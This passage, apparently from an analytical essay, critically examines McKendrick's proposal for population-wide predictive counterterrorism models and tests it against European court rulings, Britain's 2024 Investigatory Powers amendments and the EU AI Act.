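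The Luxembourg court is stricter and expects surveillance to be targeted. In 2016 it ruled against British legislation on communications data, holding that EU law prohibits "general and indiscriminate" retention of traffic and location data. McKendrick suggests that the problem was that the data had no link to a specific aim, and that blanket retention may not be wrong in principle. That reading is generous, since a search of the whole population is untargeted by design.

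A German case she describes raises the same difficulty. The authorities looked for terrorist "sleeper cells" by selecting people on characteristics such as religion and checking them against other databases. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled this unconstitutional. There was no specific threat, and the characteristics came from impressions of earlier attacks. A well-tested model could fix the second problem, but the authorities would still be searching people whom nobody suspected, quite possibly without a specific threat.

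### Problems with the existing rules

McKendrick finds that states have not agreed on basic norms. A UN resolution on digital privacy calls on them to follow international law, but they disagree about what counts as "arbitrary" interference, so the resolution constrains them only weakly. The 2026 book chapter *Human Rights related to AI in Counterterrorism* still finds too little clarity about how human rights law governs these systems.

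She also worries about companies, which have more freedom than governments in how they use customer data. Governments may be able to buy data that they cannot legally intercept. Twitter blocked government agencies from some tools for analysing its data, but she thinks such promises are mostly rhetorical while other firms can still get the same data. Companies also decide how much to disclose about their dealings with governments.

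People wrongly affected by these predictions have little redress. The EU's data protection regulation gives people rights over fully automated decisions, but it is unclear whether minor human involvement removes those rights, and government agencies are exempt. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal hears complaints about surveillance and has ruled against the government, but some of its proceedings are secret and the public finds it hard to use.

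### The case for wider access

McKendrick bases her central argument on the fact that restrictions on access to data can be arbitrary. British and American agencies have broader powers over foreign communications than domestic ones, yet a message between two people in the same city may travel through a server abroad. American agencies use software to filter out their own citizens' messages, but the software has to analyse those messages to filter them. Such limits leave agencies with incomplete data and do not reliably protect anyone.

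McKendrick proposes giving agencies wider access to the less intrusive kinds of public data, including data about their own citizens, under much stricter rules on use, because incomplete data produces poor models. If the models worked, the state could use its more invasive surveillance on fewer people. She acknowledges that her proposal requires collecting and analysing domestic data in bulk, which liberal democracies did not then accept for counterterrorism.

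She sets five main conditions:

- Developers must validate a model before anyone uses it.
- Software must carry out the first stage of analysis, with no human reading the data.
- Technical controls, such as access logs, must prevent misuse.
- An agency may keep its access to a type of data only while those data have enough predictive value.
- A person who understands the model's limits must decide on any intervention.

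All of these depend on measuring a model's performance. An agency that knows a model's recall, precision and errors for different groups can give a court those figures to weigh, and might also publish some of them. McKendrick imagines an airport telling travellers that a model had halved the number of people searched, to reassure them that officers were not simply selecting by race.

She also favours central oversight of these systems. This would not require one large database, because separate models could run on different companies' data and send only their results to a central body.

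The argument is strongest where existing limits really are arbitrary. But McKendrick underrates how much easier it is to check compliance with rules on access than with rules on use. An inspector can establish fairly quickly whether an agency holds a dataset, while checking how the agency used it means following thousands of queries and model runs. A later government can also relax rules on use when it already holds the data.

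### One record, from collection to deletion

Imagine a nurse called Hannah who buys a one-way ticket to a Turkish city near the Syrian border and pays in cash. She is going to volunteer at a clinic. Under McKendrick's conditions, her booking would go through roughly these steps:

1. Before the system goes live, developers test the model on old records and compare its errors across different groups. If it performs badly, the agency has no grounds for collecting Hannah's booking.
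2. Once the model passes, the booking enters the dataset. Only authorised models can query it, so an officer who is curious about Hannah cannot type in her name. The system logs every access.
3. The model scores the booking. If the score is low, the software deletes the record and no human ever sees it. This is what happens to almost everyone.
4. If the score is high, an analyst who knows how often the model is wrong looks at the case. The score is a reason to look and proves nothing. The analyst finds the clinic's public list of volunteers and closes the case.
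5. If the analyst remains suspicious, further investigation needs its own authorisation. Any restriction on Hannah has to depend on evidence from that investigation.
6. Auditors later check whether ticket data still improve the predictions. If they do not, the agency loses access to everyone's bookings.

The third step is complicated because a single booking is weak evidence, and a useful model would probably look for patterns over months, as SKYNET did with phone records. The agency would then have to keep Hannah's earlier bookings in case a later one made them significant, which starts to resemble the blanket retention that early deletion should replace. McKendrick sets no time limit. She suggests that people whose data an agency kept for no reason might have a right to redress, but Hannah could hardly use that right if nobody told her about the flag.

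### Whether a machine intrudes less than a reader

The whole scheme depends on the claim that software reading Hannah's booking intrudes on her less than an officer reading it. McKendrick says that courts had not settled this, and not all of her examples support it. In one, from 2017, the EU's Court of Justice blocked an agreement to send airline passenger data to Canada, partly because the data would be analysed automatically.

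The European Court of Human Rights has since given a fuller answer in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021). In the court's view, the right to privacy applies from the moment of interception, and the intrusion grows as the material goes through automated searching, human examination and use. The court rejected the British government's argument that the only meaningful intrusion comes when the agencies select a communication for examination.

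This supports part of her claim. The judges thought that intercepting communications and immediately discarding some of them was not a particularly significant interference, and that safeguards were most needed once an analyst examined someone's information. But they also held that merely storing private data is an interference, even if only a computer can make sense of them, and that automatic processing makes safeguards more important. They were not persuaded that collecting metadata in bulk is necessarily less intrusive than collecting content, because metadata can reveal a person's movements and social circle. McKendrick recognises that danger, but it makes it harder to tell which data are "less intrusive", as she puts it.

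Suppose an agency now investigates 20,000 people, and using a model to scan 50 million would reduce that number to 4,000. The scans would spare 16,000 people an investigation. If intrusions can be added up at all, the total would fall only if a scan is less than about one three-thousandth as intrusive as an investigation. That seems plausible for a ticket that software reads and deletes within seconds, but much less plausible for a scan of a year of somebody's messages and movements.

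McKendrick compares automated analysis with blanket retention, where the state keeps the data anyway, and early deletion is clearly an improvement on that. But if the alternative is never collecting the data, automated analysis is an additional intrusion that needs its own justification.

British researchers have left the question open. Babuta, Oswald and Janjeva (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and UK National Security*, a study that GCHQ commissioned, note that AI could reduce the amount of personal data people read. They also report the opposing view that processing is equally intrusive whether a person or a machine does it, and point out that agencies may analyse material they previously had no capacity to examine. This extra analysis could easily cancel out the benefit. Janjeva, Calder and Oswald (2023), in *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI*, later developed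 a framework for judging the proportionality of automated analysis, close to the kind of standard McKendrick wanted.

### Needing the data before the proof

Her conditions are also circular, because an agency must show that a model works before it gets the data it needs to show this. McKendrick recognises the problem and admits that experiments on historical records would compromise people's privacy with no immediate link to a legitimate aim. She would accept them only if there were a reasonable chance of producing a useful model.

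Developers can reduce this circularity by running a trial without everyone's records, combining data on known terrorists with a random sample of other people. If the true false positive rate were 0.008%, a sample of one million, or 2% of a population of 50 million, would produce about 80 false alarms, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly a fifth. The agency could seal the data, ban any investigation based on the results and delete everything afterwards. But the estimate of recall would still rest on a few known cases, as SKYNET's did, and the terrorists the authorities caught may not resemble the ones they missed.

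Someone still has to decide what a "reasonable chance" is before there are any results, and an agency that wants the data has an incentive to be optimistic. McKendrick asks for proof about the model. Privacy International (2025), a British campaign group, goes further in a submission to the UN, arguing that some of the risks cannot be adequately mitigated and that a government should have to demonstrate that it can protect rights before it even designs such a system.

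### Objections and her replies

Critics have mostly addressed predictive counterterrorism in general. ICCT's *States' Prevention of Terrorism and the Rule of Law* (2022), for example, covers much of the same ground as the Chatham House paper but does not mention McKendrick.

McKendrick herself worries that people who feel watched may avoid controversial subjects or groups, known as a chilling effect. She cites research in which even a picture of eyes changed people's behaviour. But political dissent continued after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance programmes in 2013, and people shared more about themselves online. She concludes that the effect of automated surveillance is speculative and leaves governments to anticipate it when they write the law. This is her weakest reply, because deleting Hannah's record protects Hannah from an analyst but will not change how she behaves if she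 does not know or believe that it is deleted.

Another fear is that officials will act on a computer's prediction alone, and so lower the standard of proof. McKendrick replies that a prediction shows only a possibility, and that an informed person must make the decision. Her 2017 warning about officers who approve machine output at a glance applies here too. ICCT adds that some states had already lowered the legal threshold for action. In 2006 the Netherlands replaced "reasonable suspicion" with "indications" as the requirement for using special investigative powers in terrorism cases. Under such a low threshold, a high score might be enough for a human decision-maker to act lawfully.

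ICCT also argues that people cannot effectively challenge a measure if nobody can explain why the model selected them. McKendrick's answer relies mostly on published performance figures. These would be of little use to Hannah, because knowing that a model is right 10% of the time would not explain why it selected her.

She takes the spread of counterterrorism tools into ordinary policing very seriously. To counter terrorism, New York's police installed the Domain Awareness System, which combines 3,000 cameras and number-plate readers with other sensors. An appraisal found very few cases where it had served that purpose. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, the police set an alert for the attackers' car, but officers elsewhere stopped it before it reached New York. The suspicious packages the system found were all false alarms. She proposes letting only pre-authorised models query the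 data. This would stop casual searches by individual officers, but it would not stop a government from authorising a model for burglary or benefit fraud, which would take little extra work once the data and software exist.

Finally, governments stretch the word "terrorist" to suit their politics. McKendrick concedes that regulation does not fully remove this risk, but replies that many counterterrorism powers can be abused and need constant monitoring. ICCT points to Xinjiang, where China has used predictive software to pick out Uyghurs, many of whom it then detained without trial. Her validation requirement would not prevent this, because if a government labels peaceful dissidents as terrorists, a model that finds more dissidents will pass its tests. In *Construct Validity in Automated Counterterrorism Analysis*, Yee (2024) also criticizes the definitions of "terrorist" in current AI systems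 as difficult to justify. McKendrick's scheme therefore suits only a state whose courts and legislature can already restrain its security services.

### Strasbourg's rulings on bulk interception

In 2018, the European Court of Human Rights accepted Sweden's bulk interception of communications but found fault with Britain's. McKendrick used the Swedish case to show that a fairly broad limit could be enough with independent oversight. In May 2021 the court's highest formation, the Grand Chamber, ruled against both countries.

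The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Sweden by 15 votes to 2, according to its *Insufficient safeguards in bulk signals-intelligence gathering risked arbitrariness and abuse* (2021). The judges accepted the system's main features but found that Sweden had no clear rule on destroying intercepted material that contained no personal data, no duty to consider privacy before sharing intelligence abroad, and no effective review afterwards. Sweden changed its law in 2024, and the Council of Europe's *Sweden* announcement confirms that the body supervising the judgment has closed the case.

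The defects in Britain's surveillance regime were closer to McKendrick's concerns. The European Court of Human Rights' *UK surveillance regime* (2021) lists three: warrants were not independently authorised, warrant applications did not include categories of search terms, and search terms linked to a particular person lacked prior internal approval. The ruling covers only a law from 2000, which Parliament had replaced in 2016.

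The judges allowed bulk interception subject to "end-to-end safeguards", with checks on necessity and proportionality at every stage, independent authorisation at the start and independent review afterwards. This resembles McKendrick's preference for regulating use, although the judges set no standard of measured accuracy. It falls well short of approving her scheme, because they were dealing with cross-border communications, which agencies mostly intercept for foreign intelligence, whereas she would include routine domestic data. Some lawyers still think the court conceded too much. *Big Brother's Little, More Dangerous Brother* (Verfassungsblog, 2021) agrees with those who call the rulings a "grand normalization of mass surveillance".

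### Britain's 2024 Act

The UK has since adopted something close to the part of her argument about access. According to the Home Office's *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024), the 2016 law was restricting the intelligence services' use of machine learning, including training models to avoid bias. McKendrick had similarly argued that limiting access can make it harder to build fairer models. There is no sign that she influenced the change, which the Home Office attributes to the Home Secretary's review and an independent review by Lord Anderson.

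The new rules cover bulk personal datasets, which contain information about many people, most of whom are of no interest to the intelligence services. Since October 2024, lighter safeguards have applied where people could have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy. The *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* (2024) lists factors for judging this, such as whether people made the data public themselves and how widely known the data are. The Home Office gives online encyclopaedias and established news media as examples, and describes a model that learns to recognise weapons in images, which is very different from scoring Hannah's travel.

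An authorisation lasts 12 months, and the agency must cancel it if holding the data is no longer necessary or proportionate. This resembles McKendrick's rule that access should end when data stop being useful, but the agency does not have to measure the data's predictive value. Under the *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024*, an independent judicial commissioner reviews only whether the data belong in the low-privacy category, while the agency judges necessity and proportionality. Once a commissioner has approved a whole category, the agency can add individual datasets to it without asking again. Britain has widened access without adopting the strict tests that were supposed to justify it.

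Separate rules on datasets held by outside organisations came fully into force on 25 April 2025, under *The Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2025*. An intelligence service now needs a warrant to examine such data on the holder's systems, whether or not it pays for access. The rules partly address McKendrick's concern about governments buying data they cannot collect. They could also suit her idea of sending models to separate datasets, though the Act does not set up such a system.

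Privacy International's *PI response to Home Office consultation on codes of practice* criticises the draft codes under the Act as ambiguous and open to arbitrary use. Public scrutiny may not make up for these flaws. Computer Weekly's *AI in national security raises proportionality and privacy concerns* reports on a 2025 study that found low public awareness of what national security agencies do. McKendrick had also identified this weakness in democratic oversight.

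### The EU's AI Act

The EU has been stricter with the police. Since February 2025, Article 5 of its AI Act has banned systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. McKendrick also insists on human judgement, but in her system the model picks out Hannah first and a person looks for facts afterwards, so a police force that used it might well break the ban.

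An intelligence service probably would not, because Article 2 excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act does not bind British agencies in any case. The exclusion leaves secret services, the most likely users of population-wide prediction, outside the EU's most specific rule on the subject, and it gives governments a reason to describe borderline projects as national security. Tech Policy Press' *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* warns of this, citing software that France deployed to detect "abnormal behavior" in crowds around the Olympics. French officials justified the software on public security grounds without invoking the exclusion, but the article warns that others could invoke it. McKendrick wanted one set of rules for everyone who predicts terrorism, but under the AI Act the rules depend on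 which part of the state makes the prediction.
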